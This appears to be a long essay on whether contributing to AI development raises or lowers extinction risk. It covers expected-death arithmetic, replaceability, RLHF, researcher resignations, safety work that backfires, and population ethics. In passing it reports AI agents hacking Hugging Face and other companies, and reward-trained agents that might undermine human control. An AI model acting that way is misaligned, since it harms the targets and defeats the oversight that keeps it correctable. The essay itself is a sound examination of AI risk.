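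An idea can also be replaceable, if someone else would have developed it. Christiano worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains AI models on people's ratings of their behaviour. He argues that RLHF had little effect on AI companies' profits when he wrote, and that it was increasingly certain that someone would have done the work anyway. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* cites this passage as an example of a dangerous argument, that advancing AI matters little if others would soon do the same work. It holds that the harm from advancing AI may be much greater than it appears.

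The size of the harm depends on what else is holding progress up. Suppose that others would have made the same discovery six months later. If everything else needed for dangerous AI will be ready by then, the discovery brings dangerous AI forward by the full six months. At one percentage point of added risk per year, this is 40 million expected deaths. If some other problem will take longer to solve, the early discovery may not bring dangerous AI forward at all. Someone else would soon have made the discovery in both cases, so knowing this doesn't tell us how large the harm is.

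### Unusually productive people

The worked example is about an average researcher, but research output is very uneven. If, as one possibility, productivity were spread as in the skewed microdoom model, the average would still be 960 expected deaths, but the median researcher would cause only about 100 and someone at the 10th percentile about 50.

Which of these numbers a person should use depends on what they know about their own ability. *Expected impact of a career in AI safety* argues that someone entering a field with no idea how good they will be should treat themselves as a random member of it and use the average, even though most members fall below it. That is sensible for a newcomer, but an engineer with ten years of performance reviews has better evidence, which for most engineers will point to a figure below the average.

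The estimate is much higher for a few people. Christiano says he would "wildly guess" that his work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, but not among the top ten. He thinks he sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent in that period and brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days. The two guesses are consistent, since 0.3 percent of four years is a little over four days. Four days is about 75 times the speed-up from the extra researcher in the example. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk, four days would add 110 in a million, or about 880,000 expected deaths. Christiano doesn't accept that conclusion. He thinks that RLHF was valuable for safety, and that a week's acceleration did little harm in 2018, when few people were doing anything to reduce the risk.

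Others think his effect was larger. A critic whom Christiano calls Oliver argued in a reply to him that ChatGPT had started a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Oliver attributed most of ChatGPT's success to RLHF, which he saw as the only substantial difference from the earlier model GPT-3. Christiano replied that ChatGPT became popular mainly because it was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily use. He thought that training it on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect, and that the public would have noticed how good language models were by the time of GPT-4 anyway.

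He also complained that such claims add up to far too much. If RLHF gets credit for most of the investment boom, and so do the founding of OpenAI, Microsoft's willingness to invest in it and Google's decisions about its own models, then together they account for far more investment than there was. This is a useful warning, but not a strict rule. The effects of Parfit's four indispensable rescuers add up to 400 lives, although there are only a hundred miners. In the worked example, the marginal effects of all 10,000 researchers add up to only 40 percent of the pace of progress. We would have to know what OpenAI would have released without RLHF to tell whether it was more like an indispensable rescuer or one researcher in 10,000.

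Exceptional people are also harder to replace, which multiplies the effect of their higher productivity. Someone 50 times as productive as the average, whose replacement would do half as much, causes 240,000 expected deaths in the example, or 250 times the figure for an ordinary researcher. Few people are in this position, but they include some of the people AI companies compete hardest to hire.

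### When AI systems do the research

The formula treats research as done by people, with computers as a separate input. This is becoming less accurate. Anthropic's system card for its model Mythos Preview cites a fourfold increase in staff productivity. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, from April 2026, calls the figure hard to interpret and questions how far it is the company's official view. One straightforward reading is that AI benefits the company as much as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour.

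Even on that reading, research would go only about 1.7 times as fast, because with an elasticity of 0.4, four times as much labour multiplies the pace by 4^0.4. If this happened at every company, three years of progress would take about 21 months. One extra researcher would still make progress 0.004 percent faster, but over this shorter period they would save only about 0.6 hours instead of 1.05. If AI sped up safety research just as much, each hour saved would allow 1.7 times as much safety work, and the expected deaths before replacement would again be 9,600. So a tool that helps everyone equally need not change the estimate for one person.

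The expected harm is lower if AI systems work alongside researchers and could do the same jobs. If AI does nine tenths of the research labour and the 10,000 people do the rest, one more person adds a hundred-thousandth to the total instead of a ten-thousandth, so the expected deaths fall from 960 to 96. A company might also replace someone who leaves by running more copies of a model instead of searching for a scarce human, which would reduce the figure further.

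Someone who improves the automated researchers has a much larger effect. An engineer who makes all research labour, human and artificial, 0.1 percent more productive adds as much as ten average researchers would have added before automation. In the example, this amounts to 96,000 expected deaths before accounting for replacement. Automation could therefore reduce most employees' contributions to the danger while greatly increasing those of a few engineers.

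## Whether one contributor makes catastrophe more or less likely

The acceleration model leaves out the chance that the same person helps to prevent a catastrophe. Recall the contributor who causes 8,000 expected deaths, with a three-in-a-million chance of tipping the world into extinction and a two-in-a-million chance of tipping it away. If the second chance is really 3.5 in a million, the result is

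(3 − 3.5) / 1,000,000 × 8,000,000,000 = −4,000,

so the contribution saves 4,000 lives in expectation.

The net figure is the difference between two uncertain numbers of similar size, so a modest error in either can change its sign. Suppose the original estimates, a 3 in a million chance of causing extinction and a 2 in a million chance of preventing it, could each be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. The chance of causing extinction then lies between 1.5 and 6 in a million and the chance of preventing it between 1 and 4 in a million, so the expected result could be anything from 20,000 lives saved to 40,000 deaths. A factor of two is a small error here, since the plausible values for the effect of a year's delay in the acceleration model differed by a factor of more than 2,000.

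### A careful company in a race

Anthropic's founders were worried about AI before they started the company. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says they wanted to show that a company could build AI carefully and still succeed commercially, so that its rivals would have to compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top". He argues that if careful people don't build the technology, humanity loses its benefits or authoritarian powers get it instead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) adds that he thinks the chance of disaster depends heavily on the choices of those who build and govern AI, though people often imagine it as fixed, like the odds in a throw of dice.

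But even a careful new company is another competitor, which gives the others another reason to hurry. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, Nolan (2026) reports that Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" rivals.

A simple example shows how these effects compare. Suppose that without the careful company, a rival will certainly be the first to build *superintelligence* (AI much smarter than any human), with a 20 percent chance of extinction. If the careful company enters the race, it has a 30 percent chance of getting there first, in which case the chance of extinction is 15 percent. Its entry cuts the risk by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 percentage points. But if its entry also makes every company hurry, adding two points to the risk whoever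 wins, the total rises by half a point, or 40 million expected deaths. If the hurry adds only one point, the total falls by half a point, which saves 40 million lives in expectation.

Competition may also shrink the careful company's advantage. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026 to join METR, an independent organisation that assesses AI risks. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) writes that competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has not had an incident as serious as the one in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. If competition cut the careful company's advantage from five points to two, its entry would reduce the risk by only 0.6 points, and a much smaller increase in hurry would cancel that out. Amodei now says that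 AI companies must improve their models more slowly. That is consistent with his original plan, but it also suggests that the race to the top has not made the industry careful enough on its own.

### Leaving, staying and joining

Jacob Coxon did not think the plan justified his working for Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he announced on 8 September that he was leaving the industry. In his account, many people at OpenAI haven't fully taken in what is at stake, while Anthropic's staff understand it but "believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* quotes him calling this a "hubristic gamble"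 that a private company should not be launching.

Evan Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed. He wrote that Anthropic "is trying its best" but has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. TechSpot (2026) reports that he considers the risk from current models low but worries about what happens if AI begins to improve itself. The Next Web presents the two men as responding in opposite ways to the same argument, that nobody can stop alone because whoever is least worried would then take the lead.

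However, Hubinger and Coxon may both be right about their own jobs. Coxon worked on pretraining, which makes models more capable, while Hubinger works on alignment research, which is meant to make them safer. Someone could accept everything the two believe about AI and conclude that Coxon's work raised the risk while Hubinger's lowers it.

Resigning can also serve as a warning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon's post had over 115 million views a day after he published it. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* described a sudden public alarm and said that Senator Bernie Sanders was calling senators to a briefing on AI's dangers. Not every resignation has this effect. Several researchers had already left AI companies with public warnings, and most people never heard of them. Coxon's post gained much of its force from Hubinger and Marks, who could confirm it because they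 were still employees.

When an employee leaves, the company loses someone who might object. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep up with competitors, but he expected the pressure to make it cut corners in future. If that happens, he won't be there to notice. After four months in the job, he may not have had much influence on his own, but employees can act together. In July 2026, Nolan reports, more than 1,300 staff at leading laboratories signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development. Such a letter carries weight partly because the people who signed it still work at the laboratories.

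Benton describes the choice his former colleagues feel they face. If they stop, "less conscientious people take their place", and if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. Benton took a third option and moved to METR. He expects to do more good as an independent assessor because he is pessimistic that governments will restrain AI while nobody outside the companies can see what they are building. Whether someone makes catastrophe more or less likely depends on what they would do instead, and people deciding whether to stay or leave often have more than two options. Carlsmith went the other way, from a foundation to Anthropic, to help design the character of its AI model Claude.

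Paul Christiano also chose to work with a company he considers dangerous. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI, and its Safety and Security Committee. TuttoTech's *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026) reports that he also became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. Christiano (2026), in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, estimates a 4 percent risk of catastrophic, irreversible loss of control over AI within a year and 15 percent within three years, though he says these figures don't come from a precise model. He does not think OpenAI or the rest of the industry is on track to make the risk acceptable.

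His reason for joining is that "if OpenAI rises to the occasion we could significantly reduce risk". Reducing the three-year risk by one part in a thousand would lower it by 150 in a million, far more than an ordinary engineer is likely to add to it. His presence could also reassure people who ought to be worried, so he says that he isn't endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining and that the world should judge companies by behaviour it can verify. Some people will feel reassured anyway, but only a great deal of false reassurance would outweigh the benefit of a successful overseer. Whether he succeeds depends largely on how much power the committee uses.

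### Christiano's work on human feedback

Christiano's earlier work at OpenAI is harder to judge, because the same research may have done both harm and good. He estimated in 2023 that his work on RLHF and early language models brought powerful AI forward by only a few days. If each year of acceleration adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, those days added about 0.011 percentage points, or 110 in a million. The work did more good than harm if its safety benefits lowered the risk by more than that. If the total risk is 10 percent, the required reduction is about one part in 900, which seems small for a technique that helps models follow instructions.

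Christiano's critic Oliver thought RLHF had sped up the industry much more than Christiano believed. If it brought dangerous AI forward by three months, it would have to lower the risk by a quarter of a percentage point, or one part in 40, to offset this. So whether Christiano's contribution raised or lowered the risk, and by how much, depends partly on how much of ChatGPT's success was due to RLHF.

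Replaceability mostly changes the size of a contributor's effect on the risk of catastrophe, not whether the contributor raises or lowers it. If someone else would have developed RLHF anyway, as Christiano argues, his work did less harm but also less good, since the safety benefits would have arrived too. If others would have done 90 percent of the same work, the harm and the good both shrink to a tenth, and whichever was larger is still larger. The argument helps him only if his replacement would have accelerated AI about as much while doing less for safety.

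Christiano's 2026 statement provides little evidence that RLHF itself did harm. He warns that companies train AI agents by reinforcement learning to maximize reward, which might lead the agents to undermine human control, and says recent incidents suggest that this is more than a theoretical possibility. RLHF is a form of reinforcement learning, but he does not blame his own work for these incidents, and companies also train agents with rewards for completing tasks, which need no human ratings.

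He also now takes seriously the possibility that AI progress will accelerate very suddenly. Semafor describes him as someone who long believed that AI would take off relatively gradually and that people would make it safe. His earlier argument that a week's acceleration did little harm in 2018 is good if most safety research happens when AI reaches a dangerous level, however early that is. It is weaker for laws and international agreements, which take years to negotiate whatever the state of the technology, and he now thinks an acceptable level of risk would require such coordination. Still, even at almost seven percentage points of risk per year, the highest figure tried earlier, four days of acceleration would add less than a tenth of a point. His change of view makes the acceleration look more harmful, but it doesn't show that the harm outweighed the benefits.

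### Safety work that makes failure worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that even someone who works only on safety may be making things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. It would be kinder to refuse, because the chalk won't prevent the fall but will let her climb higher first, so she will break her neck instead of an ankle.

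Their argument about AI has four premises:

1. A safety failure will certainly happen, where a failure is an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
2. The more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. If we expect an act to make things worse, we shouldn't do it.

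It follows that we should not provide the safety measures. The authors find this conclusion highly implausible and present the argument as a puzzle about which premise to reject.

An optimist rejects the first premise and argues that safety can improve faster than the danger grows. The paper replies that safety always depends on fallible people and devices, and that preventing harm takes precision that causing it doesn't. A powerful AI might help with defence, but disaster could follow if its capacity for harm got ahead even briefly. These are reasons to expect failures, but they don't make failure certain. If the chance of failure is 10 percent this year and halves every year, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19 percent. If it stays at 1 percent a year forever, a failure will happen eventually. The premise therefore depends on safety improving too slowly, which nobody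 has shown.

Others accept that AI will fail but want to limit the damage. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this will help much against a final catastrophe, since the same fallible people must carry out the measures. But they concede that some measures both prevent failures and make them less harmful. They compare these measures to handles fixed to a rock face, which a climber can use on the way up and grab as she falls. Even if she climbs higher with the handles, she may end up less badly hurt.

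The argument is most vulnerable in its focus on the first failure. The authors raise this problem themselves, using the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. We can save only the village. If we do, the first attack kills 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but total deaths fall from 432,000 to 430,000. Letting the village be destroyed would make sense only if it made the later attacks less likely. The authors reply that an early AI disaster might make later ones less likely, since it could lead people to take more care. They add that AI that seems safe attracts money and develops faster.

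How much would an early disaster have to achieve? If it killed 10,000 people, it would pay for itself in expected deaths by lowering the chance of extinction by more than

10,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.00000125,

or 1.25 in a million. That is a small reduction, which is why the argument can't be dismissed as a mere paradox. But withholding safety measures would probably also raise the chance of extinction directly, and by the same arithmetic an increase of a few in a million would outweigh the lesson. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke into real companies, are some evidence about how much people learn. According to Nolan, OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training while they investigated, but OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on 28 August. Nobody died in these incidents, and 10,000 deaths would surely provoke a stronger response. Even so, it is a poor bet that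 small failures would stop the climb. Many people would also refuse to let thousands die as a warning, even if the sum came out in favour.

The distinction between chalk and handles is still useful to a safety researcher. A measure works like chalk if the company responds by releasing a more powerful system that it would otherwise have held back. RLHF may have been partly chalk, since it helped turn a language model into a product people would pay for. A method for detecting when a model has escaped its controls is more like a handle, unless the company uses it to justify running models it would not otherwise have dared to run.

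### Lives that earlier AI might save

Faster AI could also save people who would otherwise die of disease or old age. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. His father died of a disease for which a cure arrived a few years later. Deaths like these have nothing to do with extinction, so they belong in neither *a* nor *b* and need a separate term in the estimate.

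About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI ended all these deaths as soon as it arrived, bringing it forward by a year would save 60 million people. In the acceleration model, bringing it forward by a year also adds one percentage point to the risk of extinction, or 80 million expected deaths. The researcher who causes 960 expected deaths in that model would therefore also prevent about 720, leaving a net 240. If a year's delay reduced the risk by less than 0.75 points, acceleration would prevent more deaths than it caused.

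In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. In many of his models, even a high chance of catastrophe is worth accepting for people now alive. For example, if someone has 40 years left to live but would have 1,000 if superintelligence cured ageing, building it raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of extinction is below 96 percent. The best plan in his models is often to develop the capability quickly and then pause before using it fully.

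That sum compares building superintelligence now with never building it, a choice no single contributor makes. Waiting a year to build it would add little risk for the average person, who has about a 0.75 percent chance of dying in that time. If a year's preparation raised the chance of surviving superintelligence from 50 to 52 percent, waiting would be better for most people now alive. It would be worse for many of the very old, who may not live another year. Surgery can be scheduled separately for each patient, but everyone would undergo superintelligence at once, and few people have agreed to it.

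The assumption that AI ends all deaths as soon as it arrives is also extremely generous. If it prevented one death in ten, the researcher's offset would be 72 lives instead of 720. The cures may not need dangerous systems. Benton thinks that even holding AI progress at today's pace could be a win, and medical research could continue with existing models. The argument that the industry's money would save more lives if it went directly into medicine may be a good one for a government, but it matters less to one engineer, because investors won't give the engineer's salary to a hospital if the engineer resigns.

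The comparison also changes if we count years of life instead of lives. If AI cures diseases but not ageing, a person it saves might gain ten years, while extinction would take perhaps 40 from the average person. Speeding AI up by a year then gains 600 million years of life and loses 3.2 billion, so the benefit offsets less than a fifth of the harm, down from three quarters. If AI did cure ageing, everyone who survived would gain about equally, and the benefit would again offset three quarters of the harm. All these comparisons count only people alive now, and counting future generations too would give extinction much more weight.

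### Two kinds of cluelessness

A contributor's work may have so many opposing effects that they have no idea whether it is good or bad on balance. In *Cluelessness*, Hilary Greaves (2016) distinguishes two forms of this problem. *Simple cluelessness* arises when an act has huge unforeseeable effects but no evidence suggests they are more likely to be good than bad, or the reverse. Helping a stranger across the road holds up a few drivers, which may change when they conceive a child and therefore who is born. That child might become a tyrant, but the child who would otherwise have been born is just as likely to, so the helper can ignore both possibilities. The effect of Broome's Sunday drive on the weather is similar.

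Someone faces *complex cluelessness* when they have specific reasons to expect both good and harm from an action, and no clear way to weigh them. A researcher deciding whether to join a careful AI company has evidence that such companies improve standards and evidence that they intensify the race. These reasons aren't symmetrical, so they don't necessarily cancel out.

Adding a small bonus to one option helps to distinguish exact balance from wide uncertainty. If the options are exactly balanced, one extra life saved should decide the choice. But a researcher who can't tell whether a laboratory makes extinction more likely would hardly stay just because the salary would let them donate enough to save one more person, since their uncertainty covers a range far wider than one life.

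One response is to take a best guess anyway. Suppose the contributor's chance of causing extinction is 3 in a million, and their chance of preventing it is either 2 or 3.5 in a million. They can give each possibility a probability and average the results:

| Probability that the higher figure is right | Expected result |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2,000 deaths |
| 60% | 800 deaths |
| 67% | about zero |
| 70% | 400 lives saved |
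| 80% | 1,600 lives saved |

This method always gives an answer, which someone with a deadline may need. But under it the contributor should quit at 60 percent and stay at 70, and hardly anyone could say which number better describes their evidence about AI.

A range of probabilities reflects this uncertainty better. Suppose the contributor's chance of causing extinction is between 2 and 4 in a million, and the chance of preventing it is between 1 and 5 in a million. The expected net result then ranges from 24,000 lives saved to 24,000 deaths. On a common rule, one option is better only if it is better throughout the range, so the contributor may either stay or leave. A stricter rule, which considers only the worst case, forbids the work, but it would also forbid a safety job with an excellent chance of doing good.

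A range of estimates can settle some cases, although critics can object that a wide enough range permits almost any conclusion. For an engineer who only makes training faster, the chance of preventing extinction might lie between 0 and 1 in a million. If the chance of causing extinction is unchanged, the result is between 8,000 and 32,000 expected deaths, so the work is harmful throughout the range. Calculating the range is also a good way to find out which jobs are doubtful.

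The remaining response is to decline to make an estimate. Cappelen and colleagues mention a "probability skeptic", who thinks we understand the future of AI too poorly to assign precise probabilities. A skeptic could decide on other grounds, such as whether the public has consented to the risk or whether the company keeps its promises. But they must give up favourable estimates as well as unfavourable ones, so an engineer who takes this view can't defend their job by saying that it makes AI safer.

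For most contributors, it seems best to start with a range of estimates of their effect on the risk of catastrophe. If the whole range shows an increase, or the whole range shows a decrease, the contributor has an answer. If the range includes both, the contributor can use a best guess to decide but should not treat that guess as a finding.

### Whether not knowing is an excuse

A nurse who doesn't know whether a vial contains medicine or poison should read the label before injecting it, and can't defend skipping that step by saying the injection might have helped. Not knowing whether a large effect is good or bad isn't evidence that the effect is small, and someone who might be causing thousands of expected deaths has a strong reason to try to find out.

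A contributor can calculate the value of investigating before they decide whether to contribute. In the 50 percent row of the table, contributing causes 2,000 expected deaths, so without more information it is better not to contribute. If the contributor could find out for certain which figure was right, they would stay out in the bad case and contribute in the good one, saving 4,000 lives. The two cases are equally likely, so the information is worth 2,000 lives in expectation, which easily justifies several months of work.

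But real investigations give unreliable answers. If the contributor's inquiry would reach the right conclusion only 60 percent of the time, it would be worthless here, because even a favourable answer would not make contributing the better choice. At 80 percent reliability, it would save 800 lives in expectation. So the duty to investigate is strong for questions on which evidence exists, such as whether a company has delayed releases when its own tests went badly, and much weaker for questions that years of study would hardly settle. A contributor who keeps working while investigating still runs the risk.

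Self-interest makes the problem worse, because a bias too small to notice can reverse the answer. Suppose a contributor's true chance of preventing extinction is 2.75 in a million and the chance of causing it is 3 in a million. On net, the work causes 2,000 expected deaths. A contributor who thinks the chance of preventing extinction is 3.25 in a million will believe that the same work saves 2,000 lives.

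Money is an obvious source of bias. Nolan reports that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion. Coxon left two months before any of his shares would have become his to keep, and told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from a higher valuation, though he still owned a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares makes him a more credible witness, but it doesn't make his estimate correct, and people who have made a sacrifice have a reason to believe it was worthwhile. It would also be unfair to assume that those who stay are there for the money. Benton says that Hubinger, his former manager, has worked on these risks for almost a decade, since long before anyone got rich from language models.

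People can also be biased without denying the danger. Marks said the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are. It may be easier to admit that AI could kill everyone than to admit that one's own job makes this more likely. Coxon told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which helped justify pushing ahead. If the staff of five companies each believe theirs is the most careful, at least four groups are wrong, so staff can test themselves by asking whether they would accept their own argument from a rival's employee.

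A contributor can also decide in advance what would change their mind. A researcher who stays because their company is unusually cautious could write down which broken commitments would make them leave, and give the list to a friend who owns no shares in the company.

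## How many lives to multiply by

Even a contributor who knew the net change in risk exactly would still have to decide what to multiply it by. Suppose that someone's work adds one in a million to the chance of human extinction. If only people now alive count, that comes to Häggström's 8,000 expected deaths. If everyone who might otherwise be born counts too, the loss is far larger. *Debating myself on whether "extra lives lived" are as good as "deaths prevented"*, an online essay, lists several answers to the question of how many lives we save by preventing extinction, and some of them are in this table:

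| Who or what counts | Amount at stake | Expected loss from one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| people alive now | 8 billion lives | 8,000 deaths |
| their remaining years, at 40 each | 320 billion years | 320,000 years of life |
| the next ten generations | 80 billion lives | 80,000 lives |
| people on Earth over a billion years (Bostrom) | 10¹⁶ lives | 10 billion lives |
| people throughout the Milky Way | 10³⁶ lives | 10³⁰ lives |
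| people in space, including digital people (Bostrom) | over 10⁴⁶ lives | over 10⁴⁰ lives |

The 40 years come from Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He subtracts the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy at birth of about 73, and rounds the result. Counting years matters when comparing victims of different ages. A loss of 320,000 years is equivalent to the deaths of 8,000 people of average age, or of 32,000 people with ten years left. The 40 years also assume today's medicine. Bostrom estimates that if AI kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, people would live about 1,400 more years on average. If humanity would otherwise get such AI safely, a one-in-a-million chance of extinction means an expected loss of 11.2 million years of life. So someone who defends AI by promising very long lives should also count a failure as far worse.

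*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad 2023) explains how Bostrom reached the figure of 10¹⁶, which he published in 2013. Bostrom assumed that Earth would have a billion people at any one time, an eighth of today's population, for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. He called this conservative because he left out space settlement and minds that run on computers. Hilary Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill calculated the Milky Way figure by multiplying the 10²⁵ lives the galaxy could support per century by 10¹¹ centuries. Bostrom's largest figures also count digital people, whom computers could support in much greater numbers.

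Numbers this large may be a reason to distrust the multiplication. But we first need to know whether they measure a loss at all, and whether they are even roughly right.

### Killing people and preventing lives

Only 8,000 of the 10 billion expected losses in the fourth row are deaths. The rest are lives that never begin. Häggström calls the 10 billion an expected death toll, but it can't be one, since it exceeds the number of people alive. Extinction would actually reduce the total number of deaths, because each of those 10¹⁶ future people would have died eventually. Killing someone takes away the rest of their life, which can't happen to a person who never exists.

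Either loss can happen without the other. A virus that painlessly sterilised everyone would kill nobody but prevent all 10¹⁶ future lives. A plague that killed seven billion people might leave the number of future people almost unchanged if the survivors rebuilt. Someone who counts only deaths would need another objection to the virus, such as the misery of people who wanted children. Counting a prevented life as a death requires explaining why a couple who decide against having a child have done nothing like killing someone.

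### Whether people who never exist lose anything

On the *total view* in population ethics, the value of an outcome is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone who ever lives. A happy year counts the same whether the person living it is alive now or born in a million years. The expected loss in Bostrom's scenario is then 10¹² years of life, about three million times the 320,000 years that living people would lose. This assumes that future lives will be good on the whole. If they contain more suffering than happiness, the total view implies that losing them is an improvement. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that not everyone is sure extinction would be regrettable.

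*Person-affecting views* hold, roughly, that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. Never existing leaves nobody worse off, so the simplest version of this view leaves prevented lives out of the estimate. It still counts people who are born before the catastrophe and die in it. If the catastrophe came in ten years, over a billion of its victims would be children born between now and then. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts 2025) describes a position on which human extinction, other things being equal, makes things neither better nor worse, because what matters is doing the best we can for each person who does or ever will exist. Someone who holds this position can still take the 8,000 deaths as seriously as anyone else does.

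Possible people are harder to ignore when their lives would be terrible. Pummer, in *Future Suffering and the Non-Identity Problem*, imagines a button that would create Zeke, who would suffer for 60 years and never be happy. Pressing it is clearly wrong. Yet many people think nobody is required to press a button that would create someone happy. Philosophers call this pair of judgments the *procreation asymmetry*. *A Portable Defense of the Procreation Asymmetry* notes that many people find each judgment obviously true, but some philosophers suspect the two are inconsistent.

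Applied strictly, the asymmetry can reverse the estimate. If one in a thousand of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future people would live like Zeke, a one-in-a-million increase in extinction risk prevents ten million miserable lives in expectation. If preventing those lives counts in favour of extinction and the happy lives count for nothing, the benefit could easily outweigh 8,000 deaths, and the contributor would be doing good by raising the risk. Hardly anyone would accept that. A defender of the asymmetry can avoid this conclusion by letting happy lives make up for miserable ones in the same future, while still denying that happy lives are a reason to create that future. A mostly happy future then counts neither for nor against extinction, and the expected harm is again 8,000 deaths.

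The asymmetry is also only the claim that nobody is required to create happy people. *A Portable Defense* takes no position on whether creating them is praiseworthy. Beard and Kaczmarek (2020), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, go further and argue that possible people may have a claim on us to be brought into existence. They rely on a late paper by Parfit, who held that existing can be good for a person even if it isn't *better* for them than never existing. On their account, a possible person's claim to be brought into existence need not be equivalent to an existing person's claim to be benefited.

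Suppose, then, that preventing a life counts for only a fraction *w* of a death. Future people still matter more than the living unless *w* is below

8,000,000,000 / 10¹⁶ = 0.0000008,

or one in 1.25 million. If Bostrom's figure is right, someone who gives even a little weight to possible people will get almost the whole estimate from them. If the figure is much too high, the value of *w* makes a real difference.

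Mogensen notes that some philosophers regard humanity itself as valuable and worth conserving, which gives another reason to regret extinction, one that doesn't depend on how many people would have lived. On such a view, the end of humanity adds a fixed amount to the loss. If that amount were as bad as eight billion deaths, the one-in-a-million risk would be equivalent to 16,000 deaths instead of 8,000.

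### How long humanity would last anyway

In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (*Ethics*, 2024), Thorstad accepts the total view for the sake of argument and challenges the numbers. One of his complaints is that people who estimate the value of preventing a catastrophe often assume that nothing else will wipe humanity out afterwards.

Let *r* be the risk of extinction in each century, and suppose that it never changes. Humanity survives one century with probability 1 − *r*, two with probability (1 − *r*)², and so on. Adding these up gives the expected number of further centuries:

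(1 − *r*) + (1 − *r*)² + (1 − *r*)³ + … = (1 − *r*) / *r*,

which is about 1/*r* when *r* is small. With ten billion lives per century, the results are:

| Risk of extinction per century | Expected further centuries | Expected future lives | Loss from one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 40 billion | 40,000 lives |
| 1% | 99 | 990 billion | 990,000 lives |
| 0.1% | 999 | 10 trillion | 10 million lives |

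All of these losses are far below 10 billion. If the population were only one billion, as Bostrom supposed, a 20 percent risk per century would reduce the loss to 4,000 future lives, half the expected deaths among people now alive.

Thorstad also objects to how Bostrom describes the risk. Bostrom claimed that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred million lives. This change is larger than it sounds because the risk is *cumulative*, meaning the chance that a catastrophe happens at some point in ten million centuries. Even a tiny risk per century builds up over that long, as the daily risk did with Parfit's reactor components. For humanity to have even one chance in 100 million of lasting that long, the risk per century must be below about two in a million. Many of the people who worry most about extinction put the risk for this century at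 15 to 20 percent. In a series of blog posts on the paper, Thorstad adds that our actions may change the risk in our own century, and perhaps in nearby ones, but are unlikely to have a predictable effect on the distant future.

Likewise, when an AI contributor adds one in a million to the risk of extinction this century, humanity stands to lose the future it would otherwise have had, with all its later dangers, and not a guaranteed billion years. One odd result is that pessimism lowers the estimated stakes. Someone who expects a 20 percent risk of extinction in every century will estimate a much smaller loss than someone who expects almost none.

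In an online discussion of *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Toby Ord agreed that surviving for a billion years requires very low risk. But he argued that whoever reduces today's risk need not also make later risk that low, as long as there is some chance it will fall for other reasons. He said such low risks occur in nature, citing the nautilus family, which has survived for 500 million years. He added that uncertainty about future risk tends to lengthen the expected future.

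An example shows how strong this last effect is. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent per century and a 10 percent chance that it soon falls to one in a million. Humanity can expect about four further centuries in the first case and about a million in the second, so the weighted average is about 100,000. Averaging the risks first gives about 18 percent, and putting that into Thorstad's formula wrongly gives fewer than five centuries. The formula is correct for a known, constant risk, but nobody knows what the risk will be in the year 3000.

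But Ord's reply doesn't justify every large estimate. He suggests that a chance of, say, one in a million that risk falls far enough would be enough for Bostrom's calculation. If nearly all the expected lives came from that chance, 10¹⁶ possible lives would amount to only 10¹⁰ expected ones. The contributor's own one-in-a-million chance would then mean an expected loss of 10,000 future lives, hardly more than the 8,000 deaths. Ord's own guess at the chance that risk falls far enough is much higher, and at 1 percent the expected loss would be 100 million lives. Another participant asked him why assuming that risk stays high would be more contentious than assuming that it falls, and called this the heart of the disagreement. That is probably right, and past experience can't settle whether risk will fall, because no earlier species has built technology like ours.

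*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a blog post, makes a similar reply with a larger number. The post assumes a 10 percent chance that near-zero risk is achievable, and a 10 percent chance that humanity would then survive long enough to achieve it. Together these divide the value of preventing an extinction by a hundred, which hardly matters if the future might hold 10⁵² people. But a commenter pointed out that this reply changes the original argument, which now requires that some powerful technology, used well, could remove nearly all other risks, and that people would then fill the future with descendants.

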